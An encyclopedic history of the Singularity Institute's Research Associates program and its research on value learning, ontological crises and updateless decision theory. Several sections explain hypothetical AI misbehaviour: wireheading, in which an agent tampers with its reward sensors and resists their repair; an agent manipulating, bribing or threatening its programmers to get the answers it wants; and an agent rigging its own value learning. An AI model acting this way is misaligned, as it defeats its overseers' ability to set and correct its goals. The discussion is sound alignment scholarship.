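# The Singularity Institute's Research Associates program

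## What was the Research Associates program, and who joined it?

The Research Associates program gave a title and some practical help to outside researchers who worked on the problems studied by the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit in the San Francisco Bay Area. Associates received no salary and did not have to move to California. The program was running by July 2011. Much of the associates' work first appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality that institute co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009.

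The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on 30 January 2013, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It has since put the new name into many older posts on its website, including posts from 2011 and 2012.

### The institute in 2011

Yudkowsky and the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the institute in 2000. By 2011 it ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, for about 1,000 people. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) gave the mission as ensuring that "the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society". The institute used the term "Friendly AI" for a smarter-than-human AI whose goals benefit people.

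Luke Muehlhauser, whom the institute hired as a researcher on 1 September 2011, explained why this looked hard in an interview on the MIRI blog that month. He argued that an AI will do exactly what its programmers specify, so a goal that sounds right can go badly wrong. A powerful enough machine told to maximize pleasure might kill everyone, turn most of the Earth's resources into computers, and fill the solar system with tiny digital minds that repeat one extremely pleasant experience. Rules like those Isaac Asimov wrote for fictional robots would not hold for long, because a machine much cleverer than its makers would find a way around them. The machine's goals had to match what people want, and preferably what they would want if they knew more and reasoned better.

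Muehlhauser's list of open problems included how an AI could keep a consistent utility function while its ontology changed. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes that an agent (anything that chooses among actions) prefers. An ontology is the set of things and states an agent uses to describe the world. If an AI learns better physics, its new description of the world may contain nothing that matches the outcomes that its utility function gave numbers to. Muehlhauser also asked how an agent should make decisions when it can rewrite its own source code, including the part that makes the decisions, and how to give an AI preferences about the outside world instead of about its reward signal.

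Several of these problems fall under decision theory, the study of how to make the best choice. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* had come out in 2010. People around the institute were also working on updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent picks the policy that does best overall, as judged before its observations. Suppose the agent opens a letter. It replies according to the rule that would do best across all the letters it might have received. This reply can differ from the one that seems best after reading the letter if the sender predicted the agent's rule before writing.

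This work needs mathematics and philosophy much more than code. Muehlhauser said that programmers sometimes offered to help with Friendly AI, and the institute told them it needed mathematicians and asked whether they were brilliant at math.

The institute had little money to hire researchers. Muehlhauser put the cost of its eight full-time staff at $368,000 a year, or $46,000 each on average. Only four of the eight were researchers: Yudkowsky, Anna Salamon, Carl Shulman and Muehlhauser, who left research in November 2011 to become executive director. A month later, in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, Muehlhauser estimated that the institute had ideas for 30 to 40 papers but lacked the researchers to write them. It had about $500,000 in the bank that December, almost enough to get through the next year without any new research staff.

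### Fellows, visiting fellows and associates

Research fellows were salaried employees who did research in the Bay Area. The institute hired only people who had already done a good deal of volunteer work for it. Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed the institute's staff in February 2011 and noted salaries of about $80,000 a year for Yudkowsky and $36,000 for Salamon.

The institute set up its visiting fellows program in 2009 for guests who stayed for a limited time. *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* (Salamon, 2009) offered room, board and, for those who needed it, airfare, but no other stipend. Visitors joined projects already under way, including papers on decision theory, the LessWrong wiki and a forecasting website. By February 2011 the program cost about $15,000 a month. That round ended in March 2011, and Jasen Murray, who ran it, resigned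 at the end of the summer. When the institute relaunched visiting fellowships in January 2012, it took only one or two people at a time, beginning with Jake Nebel, a philosophy undergraduate at Princeton.

The institute did not give research associates a salary or a room. It encouraged their work on Friendly AI in smaller ways, such as paying their travel costs when they presented relevant papers at conferences. A LessWrong reader asked whether associates received enough support to do their research full time, and was told that they did not. The institute would have needed more funding for that, and the program was attractive because it supported some additional research at almost no extra cost. It is unclear whether associates had any definite obligations in return, such as a set number of hours or papers.

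Low cost was one argument for working this way, and the Polymath Project, which Muehlhauser cited in the December Q&A, was another. In that project, the Cambridge mathematician Tim Gowers put an unsolved problem on a blog and invited anyone to help. Over 37 days, 27 people wrote 800 comments, and Gowers then announced that they had probably solved both the problem and a harder one that contained it. Muehlhauser thought something similar, if slower, had already happened in decision theory. Yudkowsky had posted open problems, and LessWrong readers had proposed solutions and improved them. The work had continued through a workshop and a mailing list, and someone with a job in another country could take part in this kind of collaboration.

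Muehlhauser did not think unpaid associates with other commitments were the best arrangement, but they were what the institute could afford. Asked what it would do with $100 million, he said it would try to win over the world's top mathematicians, AI researchers, physicists and formal philosophers, and pay them to work for it. He added that many things go faster when such people share a building and do nothing else.

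### The launch and the plan to grow

Louie Helm launched the program. Muehlhauser's September interview includes it in a description of Helm's work as the institute's director of development. But Helm, a former visiting fellow, took that post only on 1 September 2011, and the program already existed in July, so he must have started it as a volunteer.

The earliest firm date for the program is 22 July 2011, the date of a fundraising appeal by the Singularity Institute. *Announcing the $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011) lists the program's launch among the institute's achievements since the beginning of 2010, and includes adding more associates in its plans for the coming year. The copy on MIRI's website is the same appeal under the institute's later name. The program could have launched at any time in those eighteen months or more, but spring or early summer of 2011 is most likely.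 When Karnofsky asked in February 2011 for everything the institute was doing, the staff described the visiting fellows and did not mention associates. Helm also came to Berkeley some time after Muehlhauser, who arrived in the Bay Area that April.

The institute announced three new associates, and a short post on LessWrong shared the news. The names of the three and the date of the announcement are uncertain. A commenter mentioned that the institute now had a credit card, which the institute had announced on 22 July 2011, so the discussion probably took place that summer or a little later. Since the three were "new", the program presumably had members already.

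The strategic plan followed on 26 August. The Singularity Institute (2011) shared it on LessWrong with thanks to Helm and Muehlhauser in particular. The plan has associates working alongside the paid researchers on the open problems of Friendly AI, and its section on expansion shows how differently the two groups weighed on the budget. If fundraising stayed level, the institute would invite four to eight more researchers in AI, decision theory and related fields to become associates. It would hire two more full-time researchers only if fundraising grew by $500,000 and stayed there. (The larger sum was also to cover other things, among them prizes, workshops and a summer program for mathematically gifted students.)

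The institute named five more associates between January and April 2012, so it seems to have met the lower end of its target within eight months. In its July 2012 newsletter, MIRI (2012) listed the recruitment of "several more research associates" among the goals it had achieved, along with about a dozen remote researchers. The remote researchers were a separate group with jobs they could do from anywhere, whereas associates received no wage.

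### Members in 2011 and 2012

Most of the firm dates come from the monthly progress reports that Muehlhauser introduced after becoming executive director. Daniel Dewey appears as a research associate in MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, December 2011* (2012). The institute announced four new associates in MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, January 2012* (2012), and Kaj Sotala is described as a "new" associate in MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, April 2012* (2012). The table gives each person's earliest known dated mention. Dewey in particular may have joined well before his, because the December report mentions his title only in passing.

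| Name | First named as associate | Field or post | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Dewey | Report for December 2011 | AI values and decision theory | MIRI, December 2011 report |
| Paul Christiano | January 2012 | Mathematics and theoretical computer science | MIRI, January 2012 report |
| Tyrrell McAllister | January 2012 | Not stated | MIRI, January 2012 report |
| János Kramár | January 2012 | Not stated | MIRI, January 2012 report |
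| Mihály Bárász | January 2012 | Worked at Google Switzerland | MIRI, January 2012 report |
| Kaj Sotala | April 2012 | Digital minds and brain uploading | MIRI, April 2012 report |

It is not known when some other associates joined. Bill Hibbard and Joshua Fox were associates by about the end of 2012, when the institute's count of its associates' work for the year included two conference papers by Hibbard and an article Fox wrote with Roman Yampolskiy. Vladimir Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov, who wrote about decision theory on LessWrong, were also associates.

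Peter de Blanc is the hardest to place because he had another role first. In his notes of February 2011, Karnofsky described him as a "research fellow" who had submitted a paper to that year's conference on artificial general intelligence. Unlike Yudkowsky and Salamon, he received room, board and $1,500 a month, as did Murray and another researcher, Steve Rayhawk. The remaining visitors received only room and board. By September de Blanc was apparently no longer a fellow, since Muehlhauser did not include him among the four research fellows on the full-time staff. He may have become an associate between February and September, perhaps when the visiting program wound down in March, but no dated announcement confirms this.

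### Practical work

The associates mainly did research. Dewey and de Blanc wrote about the values of AI systems, and others worked on decision theory and logic. The monthly reports include little of this work and mostly cover fundraising, the Summit and the staff's own writing. For December 2011, MIRI listed a wide range of unpublished research, from anthropics (reasoning that accounts for the conditions of one's own existence) to AI architectures, and credited the associates with part of it. Its only example was a LessWrong post, *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop, which no real computer can do for all programs.

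Some associates also did work that a larger organization would have given to its staff. Dewey, for example, supplied a new template for the institute's research publications. By April 2012, remote collaborators were converting the institute's older articles to a new template, apparently Dewey's. By July, most of its papers were in the new format, with every reference checked by hand.

Christiano worked with several staff members and a few others on SPARC, a rationality camp for high school students with exceptional mathematical ability. MIRI said the camp was partly a way to find young mathematicians who might later help with its research. Its strategic plan had already listed a summer program for such students among the things it would do with another $500,000.

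In April 2012, Sotala had two papers about to appear in the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*, one on the advantages that digital minds might have over human ones and the other on brain uploads that merge into group minds. He was also writing a booklet with Muehlhauser for organizers of local LessWrong meetups, and by July the institute had published a guide on the subject. It hired him as a research fellow in late 2012.

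## What did Daniel Dewey and Peter de Blanc contribute?

Dewey and de Blanc each wrote a paper in 2011 about giving an AI a goal that still works after the AI has learned more than its designers knew. Dewey's paper addressed goals that designers cannot write down in full, and de Blanc's addressed goals whose terms go out of date. De Blanc submitted his paper first, on 19 May. Dewey's appeared that August in the proceedings of AGI-11, a conference on artificial general intelligence in Mountain View, California.

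It is not clear that either author was an associate yet. De Blanc's paper lists the institute as his affiliation but gives no title, and the earliest known mention of Dewey's title is in the December 2011 report.

### Why reward is a risky goal

In reinforcement learning, a machine receives numerical rewards and learns to act to make their total as large as possible. In *Learning what to value*, Dewey (2011) asked what would happen if a machine far more intelligent than people worked this way. He started from Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run AIXI, but it shows what a reward maximizer would do if it planned without mistakes.

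Designers use reward as a proxy for what they want. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) gave the example of a chess machine that gets a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent machine tries to win. A much more intelligent one realizes that it can alter its sensors to report 1 whatever happens on the board, which researchers call wireheading. The machine has not malfunctioned, since its goal is reward and altering the sensors gives it more reward than playing chess fairly. It also has a reason to stop anyone from repairing the sensors, because a repair would reduce its future reward. Dewey concludes in the abstract of *Learning What to Value* (2011) that AIs based on reinforcement learning "will often work at cross-purposes to us".

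Designers could instead give the agent a fixed utility function that scores its whole history of actions and observations. The function uses no reward signal, so the agent gains nothing by faking one, provided that the function gives low scores to histories in which the agent has doctored its own observations. Bill Hibbard, another associate, argued in 2012 that agents with utility functions over the state of the world do not wirehead, and Everitt and Hutter found the argument convincing. But the designers have to write the function, which is easy for chess and very hard for a goal like making people happy. It is harder still if the agent describes the world in a form that the designers cannot read, as a neural network does.

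### The value learner

Dewey's alternative was an agent that does not know its utility function at the start. It has a set of candidates and a rule for how likely each one is, given what has happened. In simpler notation than Dewey's, an agent with a fixed utility function u gives an action a this value:

V(a) = Σₕ P(h | e, a) × u(h)

A value learner replaces the single score u(h) with an average over the candidates:

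V(a) = Σₕ P(h | e, a) × [ Σᵤ P(u | h) × u(h) ]

It takes the action with the highest V(a). The symbols mean the following:

- e is the agent's history so far, that is, everything it has done and observed.
- a is the action it is considering.
- h is one possible complete history, from the beginning to some final time step. Σₕ adds up over all of them.
- P(h | e, a) is the probability of that complete history, given the history so far and the action.
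- u is one candidate utility function, and u(h) is the score it gives to h. Σᵤ adds up over all the candidates.
- P(u | h) is the probability that u is the right utility function, given everything that happens in h.

The last term uses evidence that the agent does not have yet. *Value learners & wireheading*, a later forum post about Dewey's paper, explains why with the example of a drone that has to deliver a sandwich without knowing whether the customer is at home or at work. Suppose one candidate function gives 10 points for delivering to the home, the other gives 10 points for delivering to the workplace, and each has a probability of one half. The drone can fly straight to the workplace, or it can ask first and lose 1 point.

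If the drone flies straight there, it learns nothing about which function is right, and the value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it asks, there are two possible histories. In one, the customer answers "home", the home function now has probability 1, and the drone delivers there for 10 − 1 = 9 points. In the other, the customer answers "work", and the drone again gets 9. The value of asking is therefore 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 9 = 9, so the drone asks.

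A drone that evaluated those same deliveries using its current 50/50 beliefs would assign no value to the answer. It would value either delivery at 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (−1) = 4 points, less than the 5 points for flying straight to the workplace.

The value learner is more like the fixed-utility agent than it looks. The expression in square brackets depends only on h, so it is a utility function over histories, and the agent maximizes it like any other. *Value learners & wireheading* points out that changing utility functions based on the history just gives back a utility function. Dewey changed the designers' job from writing down the goal to writing down what counts as evidence about it. An abstract of Dewey's draft claimed only that this was "in some ways less demanding" than other designs.

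Dewey credited de Blanc with the idea of an agent that models itself as part of the world. This matters for wireheading because an agent that knows it is a physical machine also knows that something could alter its parts. In April 2011, Tyler shared the draft abstract of Dewey's paper in a newsgroup thread of the same name, *Learning What to Value* (Tyler, 2011). Curt Welch objected that any value learner must contain hardware that computes the expected value, and that a clever enough machine could tamper with this hardware just as it could with a reward sensor. Tyler thought that such systems would probably wirehead unless their designers took special care.

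The formula gives a partial answer. The agent uses a mathematical rule, P(u | h), to judge every future, including those in which it has rewired itself, so a future with altered hardware and no sandwich still scores badly. This only helps if the machine applies the rule to its predictions. Welch also doubted that any machine could look through all possible futures this way.

Approximations can lead an agent to sabotage itself. Suppose an agent looks only three years ahead. It could take out a loan that falls due after three years and spend the money at once. Two years later, still looking three years ahead, it would see the debt coming and start saving. The agent therefore has a reason to alter its later self to ignore the loan. *Value learners & wireheading* found this kind of self-sabotage hard to remove, because many simple approximations lead an agent to treat a later change in its own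 outlook as damage.

### Who supplies the evidence, and can the agent steer it?

Dewey writes in his abstract that a value learner can learn any goal, provided that its designers tell it what counts as evidence about that goal. To do this, the designers have to supply P(u | h), which is most of the difficulty. Everitt and Hutter counted Dewey's proposal among the value learning proposals that were "speculative or vague".

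Letting people's answers count as evidence is a natural choice. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, listed ways an agent could then get the answers it wanted. The agent could ask leading questions, or ask when people were tired. In extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten someone, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answers.

Armstrong showed why it might want to with an example called "Cake or Death". An agent is evenly divided between a utility function that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmers which function is right. If it does not ask, it causes three deaths, because their expected value, 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, is higher than the cake's, 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If it expects either answer with equal probability, asking will earn it 1 point for a cake or 3 for the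 deaths, an average of 2, so it asks.

Now suppose the agent has worked out that the programmers will say "cake". Asking leads to one cake, worth 1. Not asking is still worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask and kills three people. If cakes had been the easier option, it would have given up some utility to get the answer.

The fault lies in the rule for evidence, because an agent that knows what it would be told should already believe it, and this one does not. Armstrong therefore proposed "conservation of expected ethics", under which no action may change, on average, the probability the agent expects to assign to each utility function being correct. An answer can still move that probability from 0.5 to 0 or 1, but the possible changes must average to zero before the agent hears the answer. According to *Value learners & wireheading*, Dewey had also mentioned that an agent with well-behaved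 probabilities cannot deliberately raise the probability of one utility function.

This condition is not enough. Armstrong changed the example so that the agent can make either three of one option or one of the other, and will find out which is easier before it acts. Without moral guidance, it makes three of the easy option, with an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If a reliable source would tell it that the hard option is the moral one, it will make one of that, with a value of 1. It therefore prefers not to hear this, even though on average the message would not change the probability that cake or death is moral. The condition has to hold given any fact, such as "cake is easy", and not just overall. Armstrong also criticized Dewey's formula for not distinguishing between worlds that look the same to the agent. Different utility functions could be correct in two such worlds, but P(u | h)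 is the same in both because it depends only on the history.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) shows that an agent that can rig its learning process may do worse by every one of its possible goals. Suppose honest learning would lead the agent to goal A and a future that scores 5 by goal A and 10 by goal B. Rigging the process would lead it to goal B and a future that scores 4 by A and 9 by B. The rigged future is worse by both goals, but the agent rigs the process because it scores each future by the goal it would learn there, and 9 is higher than 5.

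Everitt and Hutter looked for a remedy in a simpler setting, where the agent learns its utility function from rewards. They proved that without further restrictions, this agent values actions exactly as an ordinary reward maximizer does, so it wireheads too. They then allowed it to take only actions for which its prediction of the reward the sensor will report matches its prediction of an honest reward, given its beliefs about the utility function. For example, a chess machine that can receive 1, 0 or −1 and has no idea which positions are wins gives an honest reward of 1 a probability of one third. If it rewires the sensor, it expects a 1 with certainty, and this mismatch rules the action out.

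With this restriction, the value of an action depends only on the state of the world and the agent's present beliefs about utility functions, not on the reward. The designers do not have to list the ways of tampering, but they must supply starting probabilities over utility functions that fit the agent's predictions of reward. Everitt and Hutter left open how to do this reliably, and their proof covers only one action followed by one reward.

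### When the terms of a goal disappear

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considered utility functions defined over an agent's actions and observations, with AIXI as the example, and found them unsatisfactory. They have one advantage, which is that an agent's inputs and outputs stay the same whatever it comes to believe about the world. But the people who build an agent care about what it does to the world, and a signal is only a proxy for those effects. The agent may manipulate the signal.

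But a goal about the world runs into the ontology problem that Muehlhauser listed that September. De Blanc called it an ontological crisis. His example was an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, and if the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new ontology may not contain atoms. The idea went back to discussions with Roko Mijic in 2009, and Steve Rayhawk, who was at the institute with de Blanc in early 2011, criticized earlier versions of the paper at length.

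De Blanc's solution was to translate each state of the new model into states of the old one and look up their utilities. The translation, φ, can be uncertain. If it matches a new state with one old state at 70% and another at 30%, the new state gets the weighted average of their utilities.

To choose φ, de Blanc considered models with a finite number of states. For each action x, a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and another table, A, gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The old model has the tables T₀ˣ and A₀, and the new one T₁ˣ and A₁. There is also a second translation, ψ, from old states to new ones. (De Blanc wrote it as φ⁻¹, although it need not be an exact inverse.) The method looks for the pair of translations that makes this sum as small as possible:

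Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

The first term compares two ways of predicting what an action does in the new model: using the new model directly, or translating the state into the old model, predicting there, and translating the result back. The second term compares the sensor readings that the two models predict, and the last two terms do the same in the other direction. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the columns of the tables. It measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another and is zero when the two are identical. The printed formula has an extra translation in both sensor terms that does not fit the sizes of the tables, but the intention is clear from de Blanc's prose.

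De Blanc tests this on an agent in a corridor. The agent's model of the corridor has four locations, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, and its sensors detect only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. De Blanc ran a simple search program ten times from random starting points. The program found several different solutions, and the best one gave the matches in this table. The third column shows de Blanc's case. The fourth applies the same translation to an agent that values the old locations at 0, 1, 2 and 3 from left to right.

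| New location | Match in the old model | Utility if only the right end counts | Utility if each step right counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 3 |

In de Blanc's case the agent still goes to the right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc allowed that someone might, at a stretch, prefer it to stop one step short, since the corridor is longer than the agent thought. The fourth column is less clear. It keeps the locations in the same order, but the middle two steps are now worth half as much as the outer two. Equal steps of 0.75 would also be a reasonable translation, and the old goal does not determine which is correct.

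Translating between the models also loses some information. De Blanc described a round trip as close to leaving the state unchanged. This holds fairly well when starting from the old model, where the two inner locations return to themselves about 85% of the time. When starting from the new model, the middle location returns to itself only 28% of the time and lands on each neighbor about 36% of the time.

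### Does the closest match keep the meaning?

The method matches only predictions, but a goal can depend on differences that don't affect them. Suppose an agent can be in either of two rooms with identical sensor readings, and its only action moves it from one to the other. It values only the first room, and its new model is the same as its old one, so its goal should stay the same. Translating each room into itself gives a perfect score of zero, but so does swapping the rooms, because the swapped model makes the same predictions. An agent that used the swapped translation would now want to be in the second room. De Blanc required that the names of states not affect the translation, so the method cannot use the names to choose between the two.

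Real models have far more structure, which would rule out many such swaps. But that structure might not capture what people care about. If a convincing imitation of a person behaves just like the person, a method based on predictions provides no basis for distinguishing them.

De Blanc presented the work as a way to open the subject and called the method "ad-hoc". The method applies to only one class of models, and the computation becomes impractical for large ones. It also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and motors. De Blanc left continuous models and time steps of different lengths to others. He also suggested studying how people reinterpret their values when their view of the world changes, since an AI meant to serve human values might need to know this.

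Readers on LessWrong agreed that the problem was important but had doubts about the solution. One commenter on *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc* thought that changing ontologies involved so many hard philosophical questions that looking for specific algorithms was "doomed or at least highly premature". Another asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives a different result when the two distributions are swapped. The paper does not justify the choice. It specifies that the model's own distribution counts as the true one, and it compares the models in both directions, but another measure of distance could lead to a different translation.

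### Later work

The institute's *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* soon cited Dewey's paper for both the danger that a reward maximizer will hijack its own reward and the alternative of a utility function over states of affairs. A few years later *Superintelligence 21*, a post for an online reading group, called Dewey's paper the main thing written on value learning in AI safety. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* called a solution to the value learning problem "vital" but reviewed only attempts to start making progress on it. De Blanc's main legacy was the term *ontological crisis*. LessWrong's page on the term extends it to people, such as a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild the goals that depended on that faith.

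Developers now routinely train AI models on human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their preferences and supplies the reward. These comparisons are a practical source of the evidence. But the learned reward is still a stand-in for the real target, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book on the method, calls it "an indirect metric".

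Even honest evidence can fit many different sets of values. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) describes value learning as a process in which a person's behavior reveals their values to an AI, which forms its own version of them and tries to maximize it. But someone who always takes the stairs may want the exercise or may be afraid of lifts, and an AI that guesses wrong could choose an unsuitable apartment for them. Likewise, when two candidate utility functions predict the same evidence, a value learner's observations cannot change the odds between them, so the odds stay where the designers set them.

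De Blanc's agent had to carry an old goal into a new model without changing the goal's meaning. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025, revised January 2026) addresses a related gap in decision theory. Standard theories let an agent be uncertain about facts but assume that its values are fixed. The paper extends the framework to agents that also refine their values.

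## What came of the associates' work on decision theory and logic?

Much of this work goes back to *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, the LessWrong post that MIRI gave in December 2011 as its example of the associates' research. Vladimir Slepnev, who worked for Google in Zurich, wrote it after developing the idea with Vladimir Nesov, a computer science graduate student in Moscow. Slepnev had become a research associate on 1 December and did not want to be paid for research as long as he could live on his income from programming. Google let engineers spend a fifth of their time on side projects, but only ones for Google, so he did this research outside working hours.

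The post led to a series of workshops and, in January 2014, to a paper on how computer programs can cooperate.

### Choosing by proof

Slepnev's post was arguably the first formal model of updateless decision theory (UDT), although some researchers credit another of his posts, from August 2010. The agent is a program that has its own source code and that of the world around it. It uses a formal system, such as Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers), to prove statements of the form "if I take this action, I get this much". It then takes the action with the highest payoff.

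The example is Newcomb's problem, in which a perfect predictor offers the agent two boxes. Box 1 holds $1,000. Box 2 holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expects the agent to take only box 2, and is empty otherwise. An agent that takes only box 2 gets $1,000,000, and an agent that takes both gets $1,000. In the post, the predictor makes its prediction by running the agent's code.

In logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. So if the agent is going to take both boxes, the statement "if I take only box 2, I get nothing" is true, even though it is wrong about what would have happened. Suppose the agent finds a proof of this statement before it finds a proof of the sensible one. It then compares $0 with $1,000 and takes both boxes. That choice makes the statement true, so the formal system has proved nothing false, but the agent gets $999,000 less than it would have by taking only box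 2.

Slepnev's agent avoids this with the first of three steps:

1. If the formal system proves that the agent will not take some action, take that action immediately.
2. For each action, find a payoff for which the formal system proves "if the agent takes this action, it gets this payoff". If some action has no such proof, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

Step 1 became known as the chicken rule, because the agent "plays chicken" with the universe. Suppose the formal system proved that taking only box 2 pays $42. It can also prove, from the code for the boxes alone, that taking only box 2 pays $1,000,000. Both can be true only if the agent does not take only box 2, so the system would prove that it does not. Step 1 would then make the agent take only box 2, and the system would have proved something false. A system that proves only true statements therefore cannot prove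 the $42 statement or any other misleading payoff. The agent finds $1,000,000 for one action and $1,000 for the other, and takes only box 2.

To move past step 1, the agent has to know that no proof of a certain kind exists. An ordinary program could search forever without finding out. With the halting oracle, the agent can check whether a program that searches through every possible proof would ever stop. In an earlier version of the model, the agent searched only for proofs up to a certain length, but nothing in the problem determined that length.

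Nesov worked out the chicken rule in April 2011 and discussed it on a decision theory mailing list. When Slepnev brought up a thought experiment with an oracle there in December, Nesov pointed out that the rule gave a much cleaner result in that setting.

The model worked for a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical agents with identical payoffs, but Slepnev had no good solution for agents that differed. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, a reply from January 2012, noted that the agent must always be able to tell which of two payoffs is higher, and that this can fail when payoffs are arbitrary real numbers. *From halting oracles to modal logic*, a tutorial from 2015, showed that the oracle was less essential than it looked by translating the agent into modal logic, which here means a logic with a symbol for "it is provable that".

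### From posts to workshops

Luke Muehlhauser interviewed many of the people involved in the later work for a case study, MIRI's *Robust Cooperation* (2014). In February 2012 Nisan Stiennon, a mathematics graduate student at Stanford, applied Slepnev's model to cooperation between agents. The two posts inspired Patrick LaVictoire, a mathematician in Madison, Wisconsin, to try to formalize Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. LaVictoire got little response online, so on a visit to the Bay Area in July he sought out Yudkowsky, Stiennon, Paul Christiano and several others, who encouraged him to continue.

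In August, Slepnev found a fatal flaw in LaVictoire's agent, Masquerade. LaVictoire repaired it in September by having the agent move up through increasingly strong formal systems. Slepnev also insisted on a proof that the agent was optimal in some sense. LaVictoire wrote a definition of optimality and found in October that Masquerade did not meet it. Slepnev and Christiano were associates then, but it is unclear whether Stiennon or LaVictoire ever was.

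The institute's earlier two-day workshop, held after the 2011 Singularity Summit, was about strategy, including whether to speed up research on emulating human brains. Muehlhauser and Salamon published a report on it in February 2012, according to MIRI's *Progress Report, February 2012* (2012). Christiano had discussed strategy at length with the institute's researchers by then, but it is not known whether any associate had a role in the workshop.

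In a LessWrong discussion of the report, *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, Wei Dai, who had proposed UDT, questioned whether such research was a good idea. Dai had mostly stopped working on decision theory because it seemed to help people build dangerous AI as much as Friendly AI. Dai thought it safer to wait until brain emulation was available or close. Another commenter replied that nobody could develop a theory of Friendly AI without decision theory, and that if everyone stopped, "we lose automatically".

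The workshops on logic, probability and reflection began in November 2012. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists participants' employers or universities but not whether they were associates, so the table includes anyone known to have been an associate at any time.

| Dates and place | Main subjects | Known associates |
|---|---|---|
| 11–18 November 2012, Berkeley | Self-modifying AI and the limits of proof | Bárász, Christiano |
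| 3–24 April 2013, Berkeley | The same, and cooperation between programs | Bárász, Christiano, Dewey, Fallenstein |
| 8–14 July 2013, Berkeley | Self-modifying AI, and probabilities for mathematical statements | Fallenstein |
| 7–13 September 2013, Berkeley | Decision theory | Christiano, Slepnev |
| 23–29 November 2013, Oxford | Agents that reason about themselves, and probabilistic logic | Bárász, Dewey, Fallenstein |
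| 14–20 December 2013, Berkeley | Self-modifying AI and probabilistic logic | Christiano, Fallenstein |

Benja Fallenstein was a graduate student at Bristol University who later moved from associate to staff. The first workshop had four participants: Bárász, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who worked at Google. For April, MIRI (2013) planned nine days with these four and eight others, then almost two weeks with just the original four.

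The group first studied a problem they called the Löbian obstacle. An AI that builds its own successor should be able to check that the successor's reasoning is reliable. Löb's theorem makes this difficult. It states that if a formal system proves "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P. A system that proved this conditional for every P would prove every statement, including false ones, so a consistent system cannot prove that everything it proves is true. An AI that accepts only successors it can prove reliable would have to give each one a weaker formal system than its own.

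The November workshop led to *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), by Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász. In 1936 Alfred Tarski had shown that no sufficiently expressive formal language can define which of its own sentences are true. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) called the new result a "loophole". Such a language can contain a function that gives the probability of each of its own sentences. If a sentence has a probability strictly between a and b, the function gives probability 1 to the statement that the sentence's probability is in that range. For example, "this sentence has a probability below 30%" gets a probability of exactly 30%. The system is certain that the figure lies within any margin of 30%, however small, but it cannot be certain of the exact figure. The proof shows that such a function exists, but not how to compute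 it or how an AI could use it to overcome the Löbian obstacle. The idea was Christiano's, as MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013) noted when Christiano gave a talk on it at Harvard that October.

The main result in July was a limitation of methods that learn from examples and whose probability for any true statement of the form "every number passes this test" rises toward 1. Participants proved that such a method can give some true statements of a more complex form a probability that falls to zero. In September, participants worked on formalizing UDT and on extending a result about cooperation from the April workshop.

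### FairBot and PrudentBot

That result concerned the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. In a typical version, each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns a player one more point whatever the other player does, so standard game theory predicts that both will defect.

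In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bárász, Christiano and colleagues (2014) considered players that are programs and can read each other's source code. Economists had already found one way for such programs to cooperate, in which each cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. But this is fragile, because adding a comment to one copy makes both defect. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but if the opponent does the same, the simulations never end.

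The paper's first solution is FairBot, which cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

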